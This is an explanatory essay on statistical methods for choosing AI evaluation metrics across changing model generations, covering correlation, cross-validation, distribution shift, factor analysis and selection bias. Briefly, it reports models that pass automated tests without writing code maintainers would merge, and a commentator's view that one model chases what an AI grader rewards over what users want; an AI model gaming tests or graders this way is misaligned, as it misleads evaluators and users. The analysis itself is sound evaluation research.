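# Choosing among correlated AI evaluation metrics when each model generation differs from the last

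## The problem of choosing a metric for models that keep changing

Developers, regulators and buyers judge AI models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. A benchmark score is one kind of metric, meaning any number computed from a model's behaviour or outputs. People usually want to know how a model will perform at real work, or whether it will do harm in use, but finding out directly is slow and expensive. So they use the record of older models to choose a few metrics, then rely on those metrics to judge newer models built in new ways. The standard statistical tools for making this choice assume that new cases resemble old ones, which is often untrue of AI models.

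OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, has forty rows of scores for six models from three companies. The rows are in nine groups, including coding, cybersecurity and alignment (whether the model keeps to what its users intend). If an evaluator can track only five of the forty in the next model, the choice matters a good deal, because scores changed by very different amounts between OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, rose from 60.9 to 61.2. The score on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work done through a computer's command line, rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar environments, it rose from 7.8% to 99.9%.

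The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and by then the headline tests had changed too. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, lists nine tests that OpenAI graphed, three of which had no row in September's table. The Intelligence Index had gone from version 4.1.1 to 5.0.1 and the coding test FrontierCode from 1.1 to 2.0, so scores on tests with the same name were not necessarily comparable. Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 was unchanged, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored nine points higher on it than the old one.

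### Models as rows, metrics as columns

It helps to turn OpenAI's table on its side, so that each model is a row and each metric a column. Here is a small part of it, in percent:

| Model | Terminal-Bench Science | AutomationBench | HealthBench Professional | GPQA Diamond | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.6 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 96.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4 | 18.1 | 60.5 | 94.6 | 7.8 |
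| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6 | 31.4 | 58.1 | 93.7 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4 | 17.4 | 60.9 | 92.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0 | 26.9 | 56.4 | 93.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 52.1 | 95.3 | – |

The full version has 240 cells, of which 149 hold a number. It has no column for the target, which is what an evaluator most wants to know but cannot measure cheaply or in time. An indicator is a metric used to stand for a target (some of the literature says "proxy"). The same pass rate can be a good indicator of one target and a poor indicator of another, so a metric can only be judged relative to a specific target.

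METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a rare direct measurement of the outcome a benchmark score is meant to predict. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, started from SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to judge models' patches for 500 real issues from open-source software projects. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have merged far fewer patches than passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged, so METR rescaled both measures against the human patches. After that correction, the merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

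In this example, the pass rate is the metric and the maintainers' decision is the target. Getting those decisions for even five models, on 95 of the 500 issues, required paid experts. The target is also partly a stand-in for usefulness, because the models had one attempt each and could not respond to feedback, which human contributors usually do.

People often confuse a metric with what it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the capability itself. But the two can differ, and *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites work in which high scores on medical exam questions failed to predict performance on real clinical records.

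Tables of model scores also have many gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks but could fill only 7.6% of the cells. Dropping the emptiest rows and columns left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. The gaps are not random, because popular models and benchmarks account for a disproportionate share of the scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard where a single operator runs every test, which ought to be the best case, but only 96 of its 548 entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

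Even 96 overstates the number of distinct models, because each of Zhu's rows is a configuration, and one base model can appear several times with different settings for how long it reasons. Related rows are common in such tables. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Models that share a developer, a base model or a training recipe form a family, and a second model from the same family adds much less information than an unrelated model would. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one setting per model for this reason, since otherwise they could have predicted one variant's score almost directly from another's.

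The rows can also be ordered by release date. Later models use newer data and methods and mostly score higher, and Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half the variance in the strongest pattern common to the scores. A generation is a set of models released in the same period and built with similar methods. The evaluator always has to choose a metric for a generation that has no rows yet.

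The scores in the cells also deserve some suspicion. OpenAI reports 64.6% for Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, while the Hindustan Times reports 68.1% for the same model on the same version of the test. When the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5.1, the model declined many security-related tasks and an older model answered in its place. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 22.90% on SRE Bench with those answers counted and 10.69% with them marked as failures. Neither figure is a mistake, because the first measures Fable 5.1 together with the older model and the second measures Fable 5.1 alone.

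### Correlation

The usual way to ask whether two columns go together is correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For each model, take its distance from the average on metric x and its distance from the average on metric y, multiply the two, add up over all models, and scale the result:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

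Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks (first, second, third) instead of scores, so it measures only how closely the two columns agree on the order of the models.

Five models in the table above have scores on both Terminal-Bench Science and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The two tests rank them in the same order, with Astra first and Fable 5 last, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.96 because the gaps between models on one test are not quite proportional to the gaps on the other. For the same five models, the Spearman correlation between AutomationBench and HealthBench Professional is only 0.1.

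Five rows provide little evidence for either figure. Two unrelated tests would still rank five models identically once in 120 tries, and forty columns make 780 pairs to compare. The five models also come from only two companies. With more models, high correlations between tests are normal (Zhu's average Spearman correlation is 0.79), largely because strong models tend to do well at everything. A high correlation between an indicator and a target is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any test might have shown it.

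### Validation, and what it assumes

Correlation describes the models already in the table. Validation asks how a rule does on cases that played no part in making it. The evaluator fits a rule on some of the models, say a straight line from SWE-bench score to merge rate, applies it to models that were kept aside, and compares the predictions with the known targets. Averaging the errors gives

error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

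where n is the number of models kept aside, xᵢ is the metric for model i, yᵢ its target, f the rule, and ℓ a measure of how far off the prediction is, such as the squared difference.

With few rows, it is wasteful to set a large part aside permanently. K-fold cross-validation avoids this by holding out each part in turn. With twenty models and k = 5, the evaluator randomly divides the models into five groups of four, called folds, fits the rule on sixteen models, predicts the remaining four, and repeats until every model has been predicted once. The evaluator averages the errors over all five folds, does the same for every candidate metric, and prefers the metric with the lowest average. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses ten folds on such tables. For each held-out tenth of the models, the researchers give their system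 the scores on between one and fifteen selected tests and have it predict the others.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that are together sufficient for the average error on held-out cases to be informative about the error on new ones. The test cases must be independent of whatever is being tested, they must be drawn independently from one fixed distribution (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."), and there must be enough of them.

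Freiesleben and Zezulka have in mind the ordinary use of a benchmark, which tests a model on cases such as questions or images. Someone choosing a metric is testing the rule for inferring the target from the metric, and the cases are the models themselves. This makes the conditions much harder to meet. A benchmark's builders can collect thousands of images in roughly the same way, but AI models aren't random draws from a fixed pool. Companies build them a few at a time, often out of their own previous models, while watching each other's scores.

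Random folds hide this problem because they can put Claude Fable 5 in the fitting set and Fable 5.1 in the test set, which credits the rule for predicting a close relative of a model it was fitted on. They can also use a November model to "predict" a September one, which evaluators can't do in practice. Two attempted fixes are to fit on earlier models and test on later ones, and to hold out whole families, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) does when it tests whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on other language tasks.

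The i.i.d. condition is not strictly necessary, and Freiesleben and Zezulka mention weaker substitutes. One, for data ordered in time, is stationarity, which roughly means that the statistical behaviour of the series doesn't change over time. A column that goes from 7.8 for one flagship model to 99.9 for its successor seems unlikely to meet that condition either.

### Two ways for a new generation to differ

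When someone chooses a metric using one set of models and applies it to another, any difference between the two sets is a distribution shift. The two basic kinds of shift call for different responses.

In covariate shift, the mix of models, P(x), changes while the relation between indicator and target, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose an evaluator has records for thirty models, of which twenty-four are small, with coding scores between 20 and 40, and six are large, with scores between 60 and 80. Suppose also that maintainers would merge half of the passing patches regardless of model size. If the next generation consists mostly of large models, a score of 70 still corresponds to a merge rate of 35, so the indicator is as good as before. But the evaluator had only six large models from which to learn what a score of 70 means, and the average validation error mostly reflects small models,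 so it may be a poor guide to the error on the new generation.

In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) itself changes. Say a developer adopts a new training method that rewards models for passing automated tests, and the models get better at passing them without getting better at writing code that maintainers want. A score of 70 now goes with a merge rate of 25, but the old rule still predicts 35, and it will overestimate the merge rate for every model trained that way.

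An evaluator can detect covariate shift from the scores alone, because the new models' scores are distributed differently from those of earlier models. To detect concept shift, the evaluator has to measure the target again on new models, which is the slow and expensive step that the indicator was supposed to replace.

METR's data contain a weak hint of concept shift. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a shift. A slower rise also need not mean concept shift. If maintainers had always merged half of the passing patches, the merge rate would have risen half as fast as the score without any change in the relation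 between them. The change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more telling, because the pass rate rose sharply and so did the number of passing patches that, in the maintainers' view, did not properly fix the issue. This is the pattern one would expect from concept shift, but the sample is small.

More recently, thezvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, every metric scored by an AI grader measures something slightly different for this model than it did for earlier ones.

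### What an evaluator has to decide

One decision is how to score a candidate metric, because a metric can rank models correctly and still misjudge how well they perform. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original but kept their ranking. That drop may not matter to a buyer picking the best of several models, but it would matter to a regulator who needs to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A near-perfect Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, would not reveal it.

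The evaluator also has to decide how to split the data. Random folds estimate how well a metric would work for one more model like those already in the table. If the question is about next year's models, or about a developer with no rows yet, the split has to imitate that situation, which usually leaves fewer usable folds and makes the estimates noisier.

The last problem arises when a new generation falls entirely outside the range of past data. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the Hindustan Times reports scores of 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.9% for Fable 5.2. An evaluator who had fitted a rule to the two earlier models and their peers could have applied it to a score of 65% only by extrapolating. The evaluator can extrapolate anyway and report a wide margin of error, pay to measure the target on a few of the new models, or stop relying on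 the metric. Cross-validation does not help much in choosing among these options, because every fold comes from the past data.

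## Why AI evaluation scores move together

The twelve benchmarks on the leaderboard that Zhu studied range from academic knowledge to paid professional work, yet all 66 pairs correlate positively. An evaluator who can run only a few metrics can therefore use one score in place of another. But this will keep working only if whatever makes the scores move together carries over to the next generation of models.

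### Principal components and rank

The usual tool for measuring the overlap is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many columns of scores with a few weighted sums of them. The evaluator first rescales each column to mean zero and variance one, so that tests with widely spread scores don't count for more. The first principal component is the weighted sum

t = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ, with w₁² + w₂² + … + wₚ² = 1,

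that varies most from model to model, where z₁ to zₚ are a model's rescaled scores on p metrics. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variances of all the components add up to p, so dividing any one of them by p gives its share of the total.

When two metrics have a positive correlation r, the first component is proportional to their sum and has variance 1 + r, leaving 1 − r for their difference. Terminal-Bench Science and AutomationBench had a correlation of 0.96 in the small table above, so their sum accounts for 98% of the variance. If p metrics all correlate at r with one another, the first component has variance 1 + (p − 1)r. For Zhu's twelve benchmarks, which have an average correlation of 0.79, that would be about 81% of the total variance, and the actual share was 79.4%. A large first component is therefore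 mostly a restatement of the high correlations and doesn't explain them.

A related idea is the rank of a table. Once each benchmark's average is subtracted, a table has rank 1 if every remaining entry is one number for the model times one number for the benchmark. It has rank 2 if every entry is the sum of two such products. A nearly rank-2 table is one where

score(m, b) ≈ average(b) + u₁(m)v₁(b) + u₂(m)v₂(b)

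with only small errors. Two numbers per model are then enough to reconstruct its whole row.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos argue that this holds for their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, even though it contains only 2,604 scores. They hid some of the known scores and predicted them by alternately filling the gaps and approximating the filled table at a chosen rank. The error on the hidden scores was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks, presumably because the additional factors fitted noise. BenchPress, the prediction tool they built on this result, predicts hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points.

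Models may have more than two abilities even though rank 2 predicts best. A third ability could be real but have too weak an effect to estimate from 2,604 scores of mixed origin. Zeng and Papailiopoulos treat rank 2 as a property of the May 2026 table that may not hold after new releases.

They also analyzed blocks of the table with no missing scores, so no gaps had to be filled. In a block of 42 models and four benchmarks, one component explained 90.4% of the variance and two explained 97.6%. In a block with thirteen benchmarks, two components explained 95.9%, but only six models had complete scores. The 95.9% figure is less impressive than it looks because six models can yield at most five components once the averages are subtracted.

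The first of the two factors looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign and similar size on it, and it ranks models in much the same order as their average scores do (Spearman correlation 0.893), with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 near the top and models with a billion parameters near the bottom. The second factor has long-context and coding tests at one end and competition mathematics and web-search tests at the other. It doesn't track overall capability, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on it than the much stronger GPT-5.5. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work linking such a factor to how much a model has trained on the kind of task being tested.

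This second factor deserves some caution because the researchers computed it from a table whose empty cells they had already filled by assuming two factors. AIME 2026 and another 2026 mathematics contest lie at one end of the factor, so it may also partly reflect the age of the tests.

### One factor, two or three

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch's page swaps these two figures, but the rest of the page and Epoch AI's newsletter give them as here.) This gap is much smaller than one would expect if, for example, mathematics tests measured a distinct mathematical ability, so it is hard to argue from the correlations alone that a category measures anything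 of its own.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. The first component had positive weights on every benchmark but explained only about half the variance. The second had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work and negative weights on tests of vision and hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

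This second component is only borderline by the usual statistical standard. But four of the top five models on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second factor are also Claude models, which somewhat supports a link to the developer. The two studies use many of the same public scores, so this is far from an independent replication.

Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in twelve tests. More recently, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance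 in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

All three studies used factor analysis, a relative of PCA that assumes

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of scores, f its few unobserved factors, L the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor) and e the part of each score peculiar to one test. PCA in effect sets e to zero. Some of the percentages in this literature are shares of all the variance and others are shares of the part that the factors explain, so they are not directly comparable.

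The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Burnell and colleagues included tasks that score how well a model predicts the next piece of text. These tasks formed the language-modelling factor, which can't appear in a study without them. Their study also had only 29 models, and its three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

The two studies' results were also closer than their headline findings suggest. Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the three factors were far from separate. When Ilić and Gignac tried a single factor alone, it fitted badly, so they added a weaker one for knowledge and reading.

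The number of factors found also depends on the rule for counting them. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if its variance exceeds what random tables of the same shape would produce. With few rows, chance alone produces fairly large components, so weak but real factors fail the test. Zhu's table had 96 rows, and its second component needed a variance of 1.57 to count but had only 0.91, so he kept one factor. A study of 4,395 models, discussed below, used a similar rule and kept five.

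The number of factors that predicts best can differ from the number that a counting rule supports. Zhu extracted three factors, although his counting rule did not support three, and used them to predict held-out benchmarks of paid professional work. They explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for the average of the other scores. This modest advantage reversed when he used tree-based prediction methods. An evaluator choosing metrics mostly doesn't need to settle the number of factors, because all these studies found a large shared component and something smaller beside it.

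### What the common factor might be

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) borrows the distinction between psychometric *g* and psychological *g* from research on human intelligence. Psychometric *g* is the first principal component of a set of cognitive test scores, a statistical regularity that anyone with the scores can compute. Psychological *g* would be a single capacity that causes the scores to correlate. Several theories of human intelligence accept the regularity, at least in a limited form, but deny that such a capacity exists.

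Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for AI. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them at once. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds. Epoch sees weak evidence for the contingent world in the Claude-like second component and in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data.

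The choice of metric depends partly on why the scores correlate. A coding score should keep tracking a mathematics score in future models if the correlation is deep, but if it is contingent, the two will move together only while developers keep paying for progress in both.

A still simpler possibility is that both scores rise over time and have nothing else in common. Take four generations of four models, where both metrics average 10 in the first generation, 20 in the second, 30 in the third and 40 in the fourth. Within each generation, the models lie one point above or below the average, in every combination. The scores on metrics A and B are then:

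| Generation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11, 11 | 11, 9 | 9, 11 | 9, 9 |
| Second | 21, 21 | 21, 19 | 19, 21 | 19, 19 |
| Third | 31, 31 | 31, 29 | 29, 31 | 29, 29 |
| Fourth | 41, 41 | 41, 39 | 39, 41 | 39, 39 |

Within any generation the correlation is zero, because a model that is above average on A is equally likely to be above or below average on B. For all sixteen models together, the generation averages lie 15 and 5 points on either side of the overall average of 25. They contribute 4 × (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) = 2,000 to the sum of products and the same amount to each sum of squares. The deviations within generations add 16 to each sum of squares and nothing to the sum of products. So

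r = 2,000 / √(2,016 × 2,016) = 0.99,

and the first principal component holds 99.6% of the variance.

The pooled correlation depends far more on the size of the steps between generations than on how the two metrics relate within a generation. If the metrics ranked the models within each generation in exactly opposite orders, the sum of products would fall by 16 and the pooled correlation would still be 0.98. If the generation averages were instead 10, 11, 12 and 13, with the original deviations, the correlation would drop to 0.56.

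A buyer choosing among the fourth-generation models learns nothing about metric B from metric A. Metric A might help someone forecast B for the fifth generation, but only if both averages keep rising together. If developers improve A to 50 and leave B at 40, a line fitted to the sixteen models would predict 49.8 for B, about ten points too high, despite a correlation of 0.99.

### How much of the factor is a trend

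Real scores contain more than a trend, but the close link between release date and Zhu's leading factor shows that the trend is large. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this change runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall, so its size is uncertain. With one row per base model instead of one per configuration, the share fell by 24.1 points.

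Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that tests could rank some of them differently.

The trend also makes some popular checks on a new metric very easy to pass. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale for 782 models to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality. The scale had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date and 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it agreed fairly well with a ranking based on human preferences (0.70 in absolute value). Zhu gave these results little weight because "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks." He also compared the scale with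 models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, but on chess puzzles it was only 0.10.

### Kearns's case that the factor stands for size

Model size, like time, may explain the common factor. Ryan Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network). He analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include logic puzzles and detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. The logarithm of model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

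Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. It starts by transforming each score, because scores flatten out near the level of guessing and near 100%. If B is the score as a fraction and c the chance of guessing right, the transformed score is essentially

log[(B − c) / (1 − B)].

On a test with two options, 75% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.39. The rest of the statistical model has two steps:

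capabilitiesⱼ = w log(nⱼ) + εⱼ

transformed scoresⱼ = L capabilitiesⱼ + eⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of parameters in AI model j, w is the rate at which each capability grows with size, and εⱼ is how much better or worse the model is than expected for its size. As before, L contains the loadings and eⱼ contains the errors specific to each test. Size affects capabilities, which in turn affect scores, and each step has an error term.

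This version had no dominant factor when fitted to the same data. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was an illusion created by leaving size out.

His own results suggest that conclusion is too strong. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The transformation seems to have removed the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. Removing the effect of size from the individual scores also lowered their average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48.

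Kearns also tested how well the capabilities predict a set of questions that played no part in estimating them. He held out each of the 19 sets in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, fitted the relation between capabilities and the held-out scores on the weakest 80% of models, and predicted the strongest 20%. This resembles the evaluator's problem, in that the cases to predict lie beyond the range of the cases used for fitting. The average squared errors on the transformed scale were:

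| Predictor | Error on the strongest 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Structured capabilities beat principal components on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap between the averages comes from one set of questions. The poor result for size is more informative, because scores on other tests predicted the strongest models far better than size did, which would be odd if the common factor were only a proxy for size.

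### Taking the trend out

The most direct remedy is to correlate metrics within a generation. In the example above, this gives the correct correlation, zero, but each generation has only four models. With four models and a true correlation of zero, the usual approximate 95% range for an observed correlation is −0.96 to 0.96, so almost any result is compatible with no relation.

An evaluator can narrow the range by subtracting each generation's average from its models' scores and pooling the deviations. For sixteen models in four generations, the range becomes about ±0.55, assuming the relation is the same in every generation. That is still wide for choosing between two candidate metrics.

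Noise also lowers the correlation between metrics, especially within a generation, where models have similar scores and random error makes up more of the differences between them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs of the same test can differ by one to three points and a different testing setup can move a score by more than five. If noise makes up half of each metric's variance within a generation, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4. A low within-generation correlation can therefore mean that the two metrics measure different things or that neither measures small differences well. Repeated runs would help distinguish these cases.

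Regression can remove the trend without dropping any rows. The evaluator fits each metric to release date, subtracts the fitted values and correlates what remains, as Zhu did. If the fitted trend has the wrong shape, part of the actual trend stays in both metrics. The adjustment also removes the real progress that newer models bring, so a metric that looks weak afterwards may still be a good measure of the field's progress.

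Conditioning on scale works the same way, with model size or training compute in place of the date. The main drawback is missing data, because developers of leading models rarely publish these figures. Only 25 of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table have a known parameter count. Zhu had training compute for 58 models. For these, removing date and compute together lowered the leading factor's share by 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 points for removing date alone. He suggests this is because later models also tend to be larger.

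Which correlation to use depends on the decision. A buyer comparing models on sale in the same month needs the correlation within a generation. A regulator who wants to know whether the next generation will be more dangerous can reasonably use the trend across generations, but effectively has far fewer data points than models. In the worked example, the correlation of 0.99 is calculated from sixteen models but depends almost entirely on four generation averages.

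## How validation picks a metric and where the pick goes wrong

Once an evaluator has decided which correlation suits the question, they gather the past models that have target measurements, estimate how well each candidate metric agrees with the target on those models, and pick the metric with the best estimated agreement. The procedure is the same whether agreement means a correlation or the average error on held-out models.

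Each estimate is the true agreement plus some error, however, and the top candidate's error is likely to be favourable. The winner therefore tends to look better than it is, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. This overestimate is called selection optimism. A second problem is that evaluators usually have only a noisy measurement of the target, sometimes from the same tasks that produced the metric.

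### Twenty candidates and twelve models

Suppose an evaluator compares 20 candidate metrics on 12 past models, and every candidate has a true correlation of 0.5 with the target. There is then nothing to choose between them, but the observed correlations will still differ. The spread is easiest to work out on Fisher's scale, which turns a correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

On this scale the errors are roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With 12 models, the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.33. The true correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.55.

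The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected position is therefore

0.55 + 1.87 × 0.33 = 1.17,

which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82. By the same reasoning, the worst candidate should show about −0.07. The evaluator would see what looks like a clear ranking, from useless to excellent, among 20 metrics that are equally good.

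Real benchmarks don't have independent errors. If two metrics agree on most models, a sample of models that flatters one will usually flatter the other. For metrics that correlate at about 0.8 with one another, close to the average in Zhu's table, the errors in their correlations with the target correlate at about 0.75. Three quarters of the error variance is then common to all the candidates and can't affect their order. The remaining quarter has half the original standard deviation, so the winner's expected position is

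0.55 + ½ × 1.87 × 0.33 = 0.86,

or a correlation of about 0.70. Correlated candidates flatter the winner less on average. But the common part of the error can still push all 20 up or down together, and one standard deviation of it would move the winner to 0.82 or 0.52.

The procedure can also miss a candidate that really is better. Suppose one of the 20 has a true correlation of 0.7 and the rest still have 0.5. The best candidate ranks first only about one time in five if the errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, it ranks first about half the time, because the common error cancels when the evaluator compares two candidates.

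Metrics that agree on most models are unlikely to differ greatly in how well they track the target. If the best candidate's true correlation with the target is 0.55 instead of 0.7, validation ranks it first about one time in ten, even with correlated errors, compared with one time in twenty for a blind guess. Much of the difference between two similar metrics is also noise. If noise makes up a tenth of each metric's variance and the two metrics correlate at 0.8, noise makes up half the variance of the difference between them.

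A dozen old models give little basis for choosing among similar metrics. The choice matters little while the metrics agree, but they may stop agreeing. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index barely moved while the Terminal-Bench Science score nearly tripled, so an evaluator's verdict on the new model would have depended on which of the two metrics they had picked from that limited evidence.

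### Choosing inside the loop

The standard remedy for the optimism is nested cross-validation, which treats the choice of metric as part of the fitting and repeats it for every held-out case. With 12 models and 20 candidates it goes like this:

1. Set one model aside.
2. On the other 11, cross-validate all 20 candidates and pick the one with the lowest error.
3. Fit a rule from that metric to the target on the 11 models, and use it to predict the target for the model set aside.
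4. Do the same for each of the other models in turn, and average the 12 errors.

The inner loop, in step 2, picks the metric, and the outer loop measures how well such choices turn out. The common mistake is to choose with all 12 models and then report the winner's own cross-validation error. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the nested procedure to the statistician Stone, who pointed out that selecting a model and assessing it need different kinds of cross-validation.

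Simulations by Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, show how much damage the mistake can do. They generated datasets of 40 simulated patients, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 gene readings per patient that were pure noise, so no classifier could do better than 50% error. They tuned two kinds of classifier by trying many settings and keeping the one with the lowest cross-validation error. That lowest error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other, while the error on 20,000 new cases was 50.0% for both. On more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was too low by over 20 percentage points.

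Varma and Simon explain this with a simple calculation. If K settings all have the same true error, and each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it, the chance that the lowest estimate is too low is

1 − (½)ᴷ.

This is already 97% for five settings. The formula needs independent estimates, so correlated candidates reach such figures more slowly.

Nested cross-validation brought the first classifier's error estimate to 54.2%. The likelier cause of the excess over 50% is that removing a patient leaves 19 of that patient's class against 20 of the other, which tilts the prediction towards the wrong answer. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to fitting on 39 cases instead of 40, but on pure noise, one case fewer can't make a classifier worse than chance. An evaluator with 12 models should expect a similar bias, since leaving out an unusually strong model lowers the average of the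 models that remain.

The 12 rounds may pick different metrics, so the resulting error doesn't describe any one metric. As *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains for classifiers, a cross-validated error describes the procedure for building a model, and the final model comes from running that procedure on all the data. If the 12 rounds pick seven different metrics, the data do not settle the choice.

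*Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting the properties of molecules from their structure, notes that selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. It also cautions against trying to cancel the bias by holding out more data. Doing so reduces the optimism but leaves less data for fitting, which raises the error. The two effects cancel at some held-out share, but that share differs between datasets, so researchers can't rely on it.

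Nested cross-validation with random folds also ignores release dates and model families, so an evaluator may need outer folds that test on later models or on whole families left out of training.

### A steadier criterion can beat an unbiased one

Nested cross-validation gives an honest estimate of how well the pick will do, but it doesn't improve the pick. For that, the important property is variance, according to Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They split the expected squared error of a selection criterion into two parts:

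expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a criterion is off on average, and variance is how much it changes from one sample to another. If a criterion overstates every candidate by the same amount, the best candidate still ranks first, whereas if it is right on average but varies a lot, the winner depends on the sample. A biased criterion with low variance can therefore be better for choosing among candidates than an unbiased one with high variance.

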